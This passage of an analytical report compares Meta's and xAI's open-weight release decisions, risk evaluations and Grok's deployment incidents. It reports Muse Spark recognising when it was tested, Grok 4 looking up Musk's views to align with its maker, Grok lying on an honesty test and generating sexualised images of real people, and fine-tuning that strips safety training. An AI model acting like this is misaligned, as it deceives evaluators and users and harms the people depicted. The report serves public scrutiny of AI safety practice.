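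Yet Meta had evidence that might have justified saying so. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. The model's knowledge of biology and ability to troubleshoot laboratory work were well above those of human experts. On a test of practical virology it scored 49.7 percent, more than twice the figure that xAI's draft policy had given for expert virologists. Meta also tested Muse Spark on the hardest practical steps in an attack and compared it with three unnamed open models. One of the three was clearly the strongest.

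| Test | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring, making and delivering chemical weapons | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Acquiring, making and delivering biological weapons | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would substantially help small groups with low or moderate skill. It therefore trained the model to refuse, and added systems that look for persistent misuse and suspicious patterns in a user's behavior over time. The finished assistant refused or safely answered 98 percent of the questions on the BioTIER biology test. Meta then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and approved the launch.

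Most of these safeguards would be lost if Meta published the weights. In its account of the launch decision, Meta gave the high rating as its reason for adding safeguards, but did not connect the rating with keeping the weights private. It could have told the public that Muse Spark was safe in its own assistant but too dangerous to publish, which would have been a clear application of the 2024 condition.

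The design of the tests also makes it doubtful that they led Meta to close the model. Meta had already decided how it would release Muse Spark, so it assumed "a user without access to model weights" and did not test what malicious fine-tuning could achieve. A company considering an open release would have tested that too. Meta's executives may still have expected such a test to go badly, but if so, they did not make that safety argument publicly.

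Meta was less concerned about cybersecurity and loss of control, rating Muse Spark's risk in both areas as moderate or lower. The model solved 65.4 percent of a set of hacking puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some results suggest caution about all these ratings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any other model it had examined. In Meta's own study, the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8 percent of samples from public benchmarks but only 2 percent from internal ones. Meta found that this awareness had affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

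Over the next few months, Meta made the model available to more people but did not release the weights. In June it released a variant called Muse Spark Contemplating, after judging the same safeguards adequate. In July it began offering Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*. This let other companies build on Muse Spark as they did on OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models, so the model itself was becoming a product.

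Some developers were unhappy about the change because they could not download the new flagship's weights. *Life After Llama* notes that many had built their projects on Llama's open weights.

### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model only five days earlier. Five days is very little time to discover that a model is safe to publish, so Meta had probably planned the closed launch and the open release together.

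SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that Muse Glimmer can run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. A model of its size would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta reduced this to under 20 by storing each weight in four bits. Meta trained it on text generated by the closed Muse Spark models. It came first in half of about two dozen tests against models of similar size from Google and Alibaba.

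Muse Glimmer's licence was more permissive than any of Llama's. But developers who wanted the best available model still needed Muse Spark or one of its rivals, so Muse Glimmer hardly threatened Meta's other business. Patience calls Meta's open releases a way to reach people on hardware the company doesn't control. Apple and Google, for example, decide what runs on most phones.

### The August 2026 manifesto

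In *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay published the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was "up and running". This is the closest he came in the essay to explaining the gap, which he put down to the reorganisation of Meta's AI teams. He didn't claim that Meta had paused because Muse Spark was dangerous or that a new safeguard had solved the problem.

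Most of the essay is about the balance of power. Zuckerberg argued that no single superintelligence can be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things, so he wanted many people and businesses to have AI agents that pursue their own goals and check each other. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He also repeated his 2024 argument about hacking.

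Zuckerberg's plan to auction extra computing capacity weakens the lawyer example, because a rich company could buy its lawyer far more computing power than its opponent could afford. The example also carries over poorly to bioterrorism, because a trial has a judge and lets both sides speak, while a terrorist with a pathogen can act before anyone responds.

He had better evidence on hacking. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to defend itself after OpenAI's agents broke in, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Safeguards that stop criminals can also hinder their victims, who may not have time to apply for an exemption during an attack.

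Zuckerberg was less cautious about biological and chemical weapons than he had been with Patel. He wrote that criminals had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused significant problems, perhaps because there was little money in it. He thought AI companies should keep reducing the risk and governments should control physical materials. If harmful examples began to emerge, he wrote, "then we should adjust our strategy". That is reasonable for a closed model, which its maker can change after the first warning, but a company can't take back weights it has published.

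Zuckerberg also argued in the essay that companies copy innovations within months, so that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was advising the American government about slowing down releases, but the argument applies equally to a company deciding whether to publish its best model, which puts it in tension with open weights. In 2024 he had written that opening a model did not give away a massive advantage.

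Critics mostly attacked his motives. 404 Media called the essay "deranged" and said that Zuckerberg writes such pieces to serve his company, in this case by defending it against a backlash. PPC Land, which covers online advertising, noted that he used the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never mentioned advertising, Meta's main source of income. The omission matters because a personal agent that knows someone's health, finances and family would be extremely valuable to an advertiser, and the essay doesn't explain how Meta would resolve a conflict between an advertiser's interests and the user's. Zuckerberg did promise a private mode in which even Meta could not see the user's information.

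Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta* makes the strongest objection to this reasoning, arguing that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between an elite that controls superintelligence and a Meta that hands it out to everyone. Governments could instead require independent audits or make companies liable for the harm their products cause. Both would limit the power of large AI companies without giving anyone a dangerous model. Zuckerberg's plan to have Meta's board approve the company's safety criteria is a small step in that direction, but the oversight would remain internal.

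Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated the announcement as the latest attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, pointed out that it came days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. The incident doesn't refute Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power, but this was an odd time for him to complain that other AI developers talk too much about doom.

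In September Zuckerberg told the journalist Alex Heath that some companies were training more advanced models and "not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous", The Next Web reported. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasts that remark with Meta's decision to keep its own best model proprietary. The two don't quite contradict each other, because Zuckerberg was objecting to models that nobody outside the company can use, and he thinks Meta can spread the benefits of a closed model by offering it to billions of people. But those people would depend on Meta for access, and his essay warns about that sort of dependence.

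### What Meta published in October, and what it tested

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model Meta had launched in August, but the published weights are not identical to the hosted ones. Meta said it had given this version additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. The software company Mixpeek describes Muse Spark Open as a separate version and says the weights behind Meta's API remain closed.

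So the model people can download is close to Muse Spark 1.2 but may refuse more often, and it comes without the filters and monitoring that Meta runs around its own assistant. PyTorch, which many developers use to train models, added support for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on the day of release. Developers need such tools to adapt the model to their work, but the same tools can undo the additional safety training, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss.

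Meta said it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon. Meta didn't say in the launch post how the model had performed after the hostile retraining that the framework requires.

That result matters more than any other, because Meta had rated the original Muse Spark high-risk without its safeguards six months earlier. Muse Spark 1.2 is a later model in the same family, so it is unlikely to know much less biology unless Meta removed some of that knowledge on purpose. There are a few ways it could have met the thresholds:

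- Meta may have left dangerous material out of the training data. It listed data filtering among its protections in April, and experiments on small models suggest that filtering can survive a good deal of fine-tuning.
- Meta's testers may have retrained the model and found that it wouldn't substantially help an attacker after all. In April they had only been unable to rule this out, which is a weaker finding than proof of danger.
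- Meta's executives may have judged the remaining risk more leniently than they did in April.

The strongest open model in Meta's April tests matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three sets of attack steps, so publishing Muse Spark would have added less danger than its rating alone suggests. But Meta couldn't use the open model to justify a lower rating under its 2026 framework.

Meta again launched the model before publishing the full report, which it promised for later. In April, a reader who found a mistake in the report could have persuaded Meta to change its assistant, but any correction for Muse Spark Open will come after people have downloaded the weights.

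Hugging Face lets people download the model only after they accept the Muse Model License, which gives Meta a list of the first recipients. The licence restricts some commercial use, unlike Muse Glimmer's, so Meta attached more conditions to the model that could compete with its own API. Kitson suggests that the release fits an exemption for open-source models in the European Union's AI Act. The exemption probably explains little about the release, since it doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this excludes the most capable models.

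### Among Chinese and American open models

Chinese companies were well ahead in open-weight models when Meta returned to releasing them. BNN Bloomberg named Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as models that rivalled the top American systems. Meta said Muse Spark Open matched leading Chinese models and sometimes beat them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the narrower claim that it was the most capable American open model to date.

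The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agrees with Wang and thinks the lead over other American models is large. He is less impressed by the comparison with China. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimates that the week's releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly in half, leaving the Americans "behind but relevant". The Chinese models were also older, with Kimi K3 dating from July and GLM-5.3 from August. Europe's best hope, Mistral Large 4, had been announced, but its weights were not yet out when he wrote.

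Chinese companies still had the best open models at the beginning of December 2026. Muse Spark Open was strong enough to give American developers a serious domestic option, but it did not give Meta the lead that Zuckerberg had wanted for Llama 4.

### The record against the two conditions

Zuckerberg never publicly applied the 2024 condition to a particular model. The wording of the 2025 letter came close, but the letter concerned models that didn't exist yet. Wang came closer in October 2026, when Meta had just launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. According to Kitson, who relied on a Bloomberg report, Wang said that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. That explanation described a general policy, not a judgement about Muse Wonder in particular. Wang named no dangerous capability, and Meta published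 no performance data for Muse Wonder that would help outsiders guess one.

Wang's statement reverses Meta's old default. In April 2025 Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta built what it wanted and then opened it. Eighteen months later, Meta was keeping its best models closed and opening a slightly older one.

The economic condition fits this pattern better, but only in part. Zuckerberg had said that opening a model would be harder to justify if the model became the product, and Meta kept Muse Spark closed in the months when it was turning the model into a product. But he had also said that a company gives away little by publishing a model that is no better than its rivals'. On that argument alone, Meta should have published the weights in April, because Muse Spark was not ahead of its rivals. In the notes to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), Wang's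 first interview about the model, given in May, the host described him as trying to convince listeners that Meta could catch up.

The timing in autumn is easier to explain, because a company gives up very little by publishing a model once it has a better one to offer. When Meta published Muse Spark 1.2, users already had Muse Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out in early September. Constantin reported that Meta had declined to say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. Muse Spark 1.2 had been closed for 71 days, slightly longer than the two months that Zuckerberg had called incredibly valuable, though the match may be a coincidence.

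Meta's decision to publish a more capable successor to Muse Spark in October makes it harder to believe that safety was the main reason for closing Muse Spark in April. If Meta had withheld the model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, it would have needed a good reason to publish the successor. Training data without the dangerous knowledge could have been one, but a company that had solved such a difficult problem would normally want to announce it. Meta mentioned only additional safety training, which attackers can reverse.

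Meta's 2024 condition forbids only a release that Meta itself considers irresponsible, so none of this means that Meta broke it. Meta said that Muse Spark Open had passed. It could support that claim by publishing how much the model helps with the April biology tests once someone has trained its refusals away.

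## xAI's publication of Grok weights

Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for 71 days before it published a version of the model. xAI has been slower and has never opened most Grok models. By early December 2026, it had published weights for only two generations, Grok-1 and Grok 2, and the open release of Grok 3 that Musk had promised was more than nine months overdue.

In 2023 Musk told Fridman that he favoured opening models after a delay of perhaps six months. In the table, this delay is 183 days from a model's first public use. For closed models, the table shows the number of days from first public use to 5 December 2026.

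| Model | First public use | Weights published | Licence | Days closed | Compared with 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 4 November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | Apache 2.0 | 134 | 49 early |
| Grok-1.5 | 15 May 2024 | No | Proprietary | 934 so far | 751 over |
| Grok 2 | 20 August 2024 | 23–24 August 2025 | xAI's own | 368–369 | 185–186 over |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | No | Proprietary | 656 so far | 473 over |
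| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | No | Proprietary | 514 so far | 331 over |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | No | Proprietary | 383 so far | 200 over |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | No | Proprietary | 280–307 so far | 97–124 over |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | No | Proprietary | 219–248 so far | 36–65 over |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | No | Proprietary | 150 so far | 33 left |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | No | Proprietary | 115 so far | 68 left |
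| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | No | Proprietary | 75 so far | 108 left |

Eight of these models are more than six months old. xAI released the weights of one within six months and of another after a year, but has not released those of the other six. The start date for Grok-1 comes from TechCrunch (2023), which reported Musk's plan to give a "select group" access on 4 November. Other paying subscribers got access in December, so counting from then would make the lag shorter.

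If the six months start instead when xAI replaces a model, xAI released Grok 2's weights almost exactly on time, about 187 days after Grok 3 replaced it. But Grok 3's weights would then have been due in January 2026 and Grok 4's in May 2026, so xAI has missed the target on either reading.

### Grok-1, without the chatbot

On 11 March 2024, in the middle of his dispute with OpenAI, Musk promised to open Grok within a week. xAI released Grok weights for the first time six days later. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the model has 314 billion parameters in a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Grok-1 uses two of its eight experts at a time, so about 79 billion parameters are active.

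xAI released both the weights and the code for running them under Apache 2.0, on freer terms than those of any Llama model. It disclosed almost nothing about the training data beyond calling it "a large amount of text data", and described no safety tests in its announcement.

xAI also released only the raw base model from October 2023, not the version trained for conversation that people had been using on X. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. For this reason, Data Phoenix wrote in *xAI is releasing the base model weights and network architecture of Grok-1* that xAI had only "partly lived up to the promise". xAI has never published the tuned model behind the 2023 chatbot.

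The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024) noted that the base model had probably had little or no safety training. This makes little difference, since refusals are easy to remove from a tuned model. The missing test results matter more, because outsiders would have learned from them what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm.

Judging by xAI's reported results, Grok-1 was a strong open model for early 2024. When xAI announced it in November 2023, it reported scores of 63.2 percent on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and 73 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It also wrote that an earlier prototype with 33 billion parameters had performed nearly as well as the largest Llama 2, and that Grok-1 was much better than the prototype.

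Few people could use the Grok-1 weights. Willison noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that the download was 318 gigabytes and probably needed about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory. Synthedia suggested in *X.ai's Grok-1 Model is Officially Open-Source and Larger Than Expected* that a company building a chatbot might do better with the conversational versions of Llama 2 or Mistral, which needed no further training. Llama 3, released a month later, gave such companies another option. Grok-1 was more interesting to researchers because it was the largest open mixture-of-experts model at the time.

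When xAI published Grok-1 in March 2024, it was the base of the company's current model. xAI has not published the base of a current model since. It announced Grok-1.5 twelve days after publishing Grok-1, and subscribers couldn't use the new model until May. These dates don't support two later news reports, TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) and one by Dataconomy, which cite Grok-1 as an example of xAI opening old models once newer ones are stable.

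### Grok 2, a year later

xAI published its second set of weights over a weekend in August 2025. Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and "our best model last year", while the files are labelled Grok 2. xAI had never launched a product called Grok 2.5, so the lag in the table runs from the first Grok 2. If the weights come from an update that users got at the very end of 2024, the lag was nearly eight months, which is still more than six.

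This time developers got a model that could hold a conversation. xAI's repository describes it as "post-trained" and explains how to run it. But the European Open Source AI Index, which records what AI developers disclose, found no base model, training code, information about data or research paper. The model card covered only usage. xAI's finished safety policy, dated 20 August, days before the release, set limits for biology and honesty tests, but xAI published no results for Grok 2 on those tests.

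Grok 2's licence was much stricter than Apache 2.0. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, research and non-commercial use are free, but commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and anyone who redistributes the model must add "Powered by xAI". The licence also bans using Grok 2 to develop or train other large AI models. Meta had dropped a similar ban a year earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes an AI engineer who called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms". That description is awkward for xAI because Musk, its founder, complains that OpenAI closed its models for profit.

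Grok 2 also needed a lot of hardware to run. It has 268 billion parameters, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. At two bytes each, they take up 536 gigabytes, which roughly matches the 500-gigabyte download described in Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. xAI's instructions halve this by storing each parameter in one byte, and spread the model over eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. A university laboratory might have such a machine, but hardly anybody has one at home.

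By then there were better models to run on the same hardware. Beebom named Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, all Chinese, as the leading open models. OpenAI had just published gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with less than half as many parameters as Grok 2. Grok 2 dated from 2024 and was in no position to overtake the Chinese models, although Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* presented its release as a challenge to China's lead.

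Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed models by three months. By that estimate, if Grok 2 had matched the best closed models when it launched, developers would have had an equally good open model since late 2024, about nine months before xAI published Grok 2's weights.

Grok 2's repository page shows little demand for the model. It lists 7,813 downloads in a month, respectable for such a large file, but no hosting company on Hugging Face was offering the model. By contrast, Together AI and Fireworks offered Muse Spark Open from the day Meta released it. Grok 2 may be more useful to researchers who want to examine xAI's choices, for instance by testing whether the model leans towards Musk's opinions.

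### The promise to open Grok 3

In the post announcing the Grok 2 weights, Musk wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months". Grok 3 was already six months old, so even if xAI had met that schedule, the model would have stayed closed for about a year, twice as long as the delay Musk had suggested to Fridman.

| Musk's promise | Made | Due | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
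| To open Grok within a week | 11 March 2024 | 18 March 2024 | Kept after 6 days |
| To open Grok 2 in the coming months | 17 February 2025 | No date | Kept after about 187 days |
| To open Grok 3 in about six months | 23–24 August 2025 | Late February 2026 | Missed by about 285 days so far |
| "Yes", when asked about opening Grok 3 | 8 February 2026 | No date | Still closed after 300 days |

Musk's "Yes" only repeated his pledge of the previous August, about two weeks before the deadline, although TechBriefly wrote that it fulfilled the pledge. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* describes Reddit users complaining that the weights had still not appeared. A summary of a Reddit thread is weak evidence by itself, but in late autumn Grok-1 and Grok 2 were still the only Grok models with published weights.

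Musk doesn't seem to have set a date for releasing the weights of Grok 4 or any of its successors. xAI also hasn't published its smaller models, such as Grok 2 mini and Grok 3 mini, although these would probably be the easiest for outsiders to run.

xAI did publish code in 2026. In January it released the code of the Grok-powered algorithm that chooses posts for X users. In July users discovered that Grok Build, its coding tool, was uploading whole folders from their computers to xAI's storage. One person reported that it had uploaded "my SSH keys, my password manager database, my documents, photos, videos, everything", according to *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026). xAI disabled the uploads and published all of the tool's code about a day after the backlash began.

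Publishing the code was useful because programmers can read it and see what the tool sends, although they can't learn anything from it about the model that the tool calls. The release also shows that xAI can publish something large very quickly when its reputation depends on it.

The models xAI sells are now far ahead of the ones it gives away. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely followed index of AI ability. The newest Grok model available for download that week was from 2024, and a model that old does almost nothing to stop one company from dominating AI.

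### Whether waiting makes a release safer

Neither Musk nor xAI seems to have given safety as the reason for any of these delays. Musk said "Yes", without claiming that Grok 3 was too capable to publish or that xAI needed more time to test it. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* pointed out that xAI published the Grok 2 weights soon after other versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial posts. That gave the company an obvious occasion to explain how it had checked the older model.

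Delaying publication can still reduce the danger, whatever the motive. By August 2025, criminals could already get several open models better than Grok 2, so publishing its weights added almost no risk. Publishing them a year earlier would have added more. Musk could reasonably defend a long delay on these grounds, even though it loses much of the benefit of openness.

This protection depends on other open models, though, and they may not always be available. If Grok 4.7 could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and other companies kept such models closed for that reason, it would be as dangerous after a year as on its first day. A company that waited for safety reasons would check which other open models were available and test the old model before publishing it. If the model failed, the company would keep it closed however old it was. It could also publish a harmless small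 model immediately. xAI has not reported doing any of this.

A business motive explains the Grok 2 release more easily. Customers had moved on to Grok 3 and Grok 4, so xAI gave up little revenue and gained some goodwill, and the licence barred competitors from using the model to train their own. This motive fits the Grok-1 release less well, because Grok-1 was still the current generation. However, xAI released the model without its conversational training, which made it harder for anyone to launch a copy of the chatbot.

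It is unclear why xAI has not released Grok 3's weights. The company has replaced the model many times, so releasing it should have done about as little commercial harm as releasing Grok 2 did. But later models may share some of its design, and publishing it could then help competitors understand products that xAI still sells. SpaceX also acquired xAI three weeks before the promised date, which might explain a delay of a month or two. The company already had a licence it could have used, because the one that xAI (2025) updated in November covers any material the company chooses to release under it. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that preparing old weights for release takes engineers away from the next Grok, and Musk is the only person at xAI who could insist on it.

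## Conduct in deployed products: Grok and Meta AI

Outsiders can't download most Grok models, but they can see how Grok behaves on X. They can judge its failures there against Musk's stated top priorities, that AI should tell the truth and not cause a catastrophe. Zuckerberg gave a different priority in 2024, telling Patel that Meta was focusing on harms it could already see.

A chatbot scandal can show what a company tested before launch, how fast it reacted and whether it fixed the cause. It is weak evidence of how the company would handle a model that could help someone kill millions of people. xAI could be careless about offensive posts but strict about dangerous viruses, and a company with a well-behaved chatbot could still misjudge its first dangerous model. The size of xAI's safety staff and its tests of whether its models could help someone make weapons are therefore more relevant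 to the odds of catastrophe Musk has given than the posts that made headlines.

| Incident | Cause that xAI or Musk gave | Fix | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump | An employee's unauthorised change | Removed the instruction | Brief |
| May 2025: Grok keeps raising "white genocide" | Another unauthorised change | Published prompts, stricter review, a monitoring team | Two days to explain |
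| July 2025: Grok praises Hitler | An update that restored old instructions | Deleted the old code and rebuilt the system | 16 hours to stop, four more days to explain |
| July 2025: Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions | The model tried to agree with its maker | Reworded prompts | Eight days at most |
| July 2025: Grok 4 has no model card | None | Published one | 42 days |
| December 2025: Grok undresses real people | Users' abuse and "adversarial hacking" | Paid accounts only, then partial blocks | 18 days to the first blocks |

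### Unauthorised instructions

xAI steers Grok partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before a user's message. In February 2025 that prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported whom the company held responsible. Nothing in the episode proves that Musk knew. But an instruction to hide unflattering evidence about the owner is about as clear a breach of truth-seeking as one could write, and a single employee had been able to add it.

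Three months later, on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. Two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to The Decoder (2025). It promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without a review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had bypassed an existing review process.

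Those precautions didn't prevent the worst episode. Over the July 4 weekend xAI openly added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI and Musk then gave three explanations:

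- Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on the people goading it.
- xAI blamed an update on the night of 7 July that had accidentally brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.
- Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", Maginative reported. He meant that the fault lay in the training.

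All three can be partly true, but each needs a different fix, and deleting old instructions does not correct bad training. Willison (2025) noticed that the instructions xAI blamed, including one about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, had never appeared among its published prompts, although publishing them was supposed to let outsiders catch such things. He also cites the programmer Ian Bicking's point that nobody can push other companies' models into Nazism with a small change to the prompt.

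Musk wants Grok to be "correct, not politically correct", but the July instruction shows how easily a company can make a model politically incorrect without making it correct, because the model can follow such an instruction by saying something offensive and false.

### Whose opinion Grok looked up

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users who asked it about the Middle East, American immigration or abortion could read the text it wrote while working out an answer, and The Decoder reports that it was searching for Musk's own posts on the subject.

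xAI's explanation appears in Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI reworded the prompts and said it would also correct the behaviour in the model itself.

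This is believable, and it means nobody had to tell Grok to favour Musk. But Grok 4 still checked what its owner thought when it had to form a view on a disputed question. That is a problem for Musk's theory of safety, which relies on truth-seeking to protect people once nobody can control an AI.

There is some evidence that Musk shapes Grok's answers more directly. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes the writer Ashley St. Clair, who said Musk would show her messages telling xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based", internet slang for unafraid to offend. St. Clair was in a custody dispute with Musk and had been a target of Grok's images, so she is not a neutral witness.

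xAI does test for political bias. It gives Grok pairs of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and another model scores each pair 0, 0.5 or 1 for differences in tone. Grok 4 averaged 0.36. Depending on how many pairs got the full point, it showed some bias in between 36 and 72 percent of them, even with a prompt designed to reduce it. This test compares left with right. It wouldn't reveal a model that leans towards Musk on one issue and away from him on the next, and it would be simple to add questions on which his opinion is well known.

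### Grok 4's late model card

AI companies usually publish a model card, which describes tests, risks and safeguards, when they launch a major model. xAI launched Grok 4 without one. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", and Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes similar criticism from Boaz Barak of OpenAI. Both work for competitors, but xAI had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

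xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and shows why the delay mattered. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 answered 60 percent of a set of practical virology questions correctly through the API and 71 percent in the consumer version. That is roughly three times what human experts score. xAI wrote that the model's biology "significantly exceed[s] human expert baselines". Meta later rated Muse Spark high-risk before safeguards with a lower virology score, although the two companies may not have used the same questions.

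xAI had responded sensibly, by adding filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. With those in place it judged Grok 4's overall risk to be low. But it didn't say whether the filters were running on launch day. For six weeks, the public could not know that xAI was selling a model with better virology scores than virologists, or what stood between that knowledge and a terrorist. Someone with Musk's odds of catastrophe should care much more about this than about MechaHitler.

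The card also shows that xAI relied heavily on the system prompt. Adding xAI's rules there made Grok 4 refuse nearly all harmful requests, including at least 99 percent of those that used known jailbreaks. The model was less reliable when it could use software tools, completing 14 percent of a set of malicious tasks. xAI's main defence against lying was also in the prompt, which told the model to be honest. With that instruction, Grok 4 still lied in 43 percent of cases on the MASK test, where xAI's limit was 50 percent. xAI can change a prompt quickly in an emergency, but employees had twice changed Grok's without permission that year. xAI also loses this safeguard if it publishes the weights, because whoever runs the model writes the prompt.

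xAI was more punctual for a while. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) appeared that September. xAI published the card for Grok 4.20 on 7 April 2026, between five and nine weeks after people could first use the model. Three months later Grok 4.5 went on sale without a card, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*.

### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 xAI built its image editor into X, letting anyone with an account ask Grok to alter a photograph. Users asked it to undress women and children. On 28 December Grok made a sexualised picture of two young girls. News reports quoted an apology generated by Grok, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write it. As of 2 January, xAI itself had still not commented.

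The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, or roughly three a second, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. It extrapolated both totals from a random sample and counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the 23,000 as a minimum count of child abuse images, but the estimate can't support that.

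Musk and X first blamed users. X said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026). In mid-January Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. He said Grok refuses to make anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, in which case "we fix the bug immediately".

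The evidence from inside the companies doesn't fit that account. One worker told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress people had been common since the spring of 2025 and that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. A complaint on X about this drew more than 27 million views that June. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. X's usual filter compares uploads with a database of known abuse images, so it could not detect new ones made by Grok. Users were typing plain requests into a public feature, which isn't hacking, and the company can hardly call the result an unexpected bug after months of these warnings.

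xAI first limited image generation to paying users, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. The morning after Musk's remark about bugs, X announced that Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothes. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear on 15 January. X had promised the block only where such images are illegal, and Americans could still make them in the Grok app. Reuters found that Grok was still sexualising people even when the user wrote that they had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recalled in October.

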